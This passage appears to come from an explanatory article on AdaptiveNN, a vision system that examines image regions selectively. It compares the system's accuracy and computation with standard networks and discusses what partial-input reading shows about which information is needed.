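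AdaptiveNN matched the 81.6% accuracy of DeiT-S, a vision transformer, on ImageNet with 2.9 billion arithmetic operations per image instead of 15.5 billion. It matched ResNet-50's 79.1% accuracy with 3.4 billion instead of 12.1 billion. The reduction in computation was much larger for recognising traffic signs in photographs taken from moving cars, where the signs usually fill only a tiny part of the picture. AdaptiveNN matched ResNet-50's 90.2% accuracy on that task with about 2.7 billion operations instead of 76 billion.

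AdaptiveNN examined more regions of an image when the object was small, distant or seen from an unusual angle. In another test, each image contained six to ten scattered digits, and the system had to find every digit on a given list. It succeeded about 90% of the time regardless of the number of targets, and it stopped once it had found them all.

Wang and colleagues' results are stronger evidence than those from token pruning, because their system never receives fine detail from outside the regions it examines. But it does receive a coarse version of the whole image, so a blurred lawn may help it recognise a dog as well as choose which regions to examine.

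A system can show that the rest of an input was unnecessary only if it never receives the rest, even when choosing what to read. The system described at the start that uncovers an image patch by patch meets this condition.

A network trained and tested on randomly chosen pixels also reads only part of its input, but in the ImageNet experiment described earlier, a new Inception v3 given a random 10% of the pixels was clearly less accurate than the ordinary version given complete photographs. The accuracy gap was about half as large when a network that had processed the whole photograph chose the pixels.
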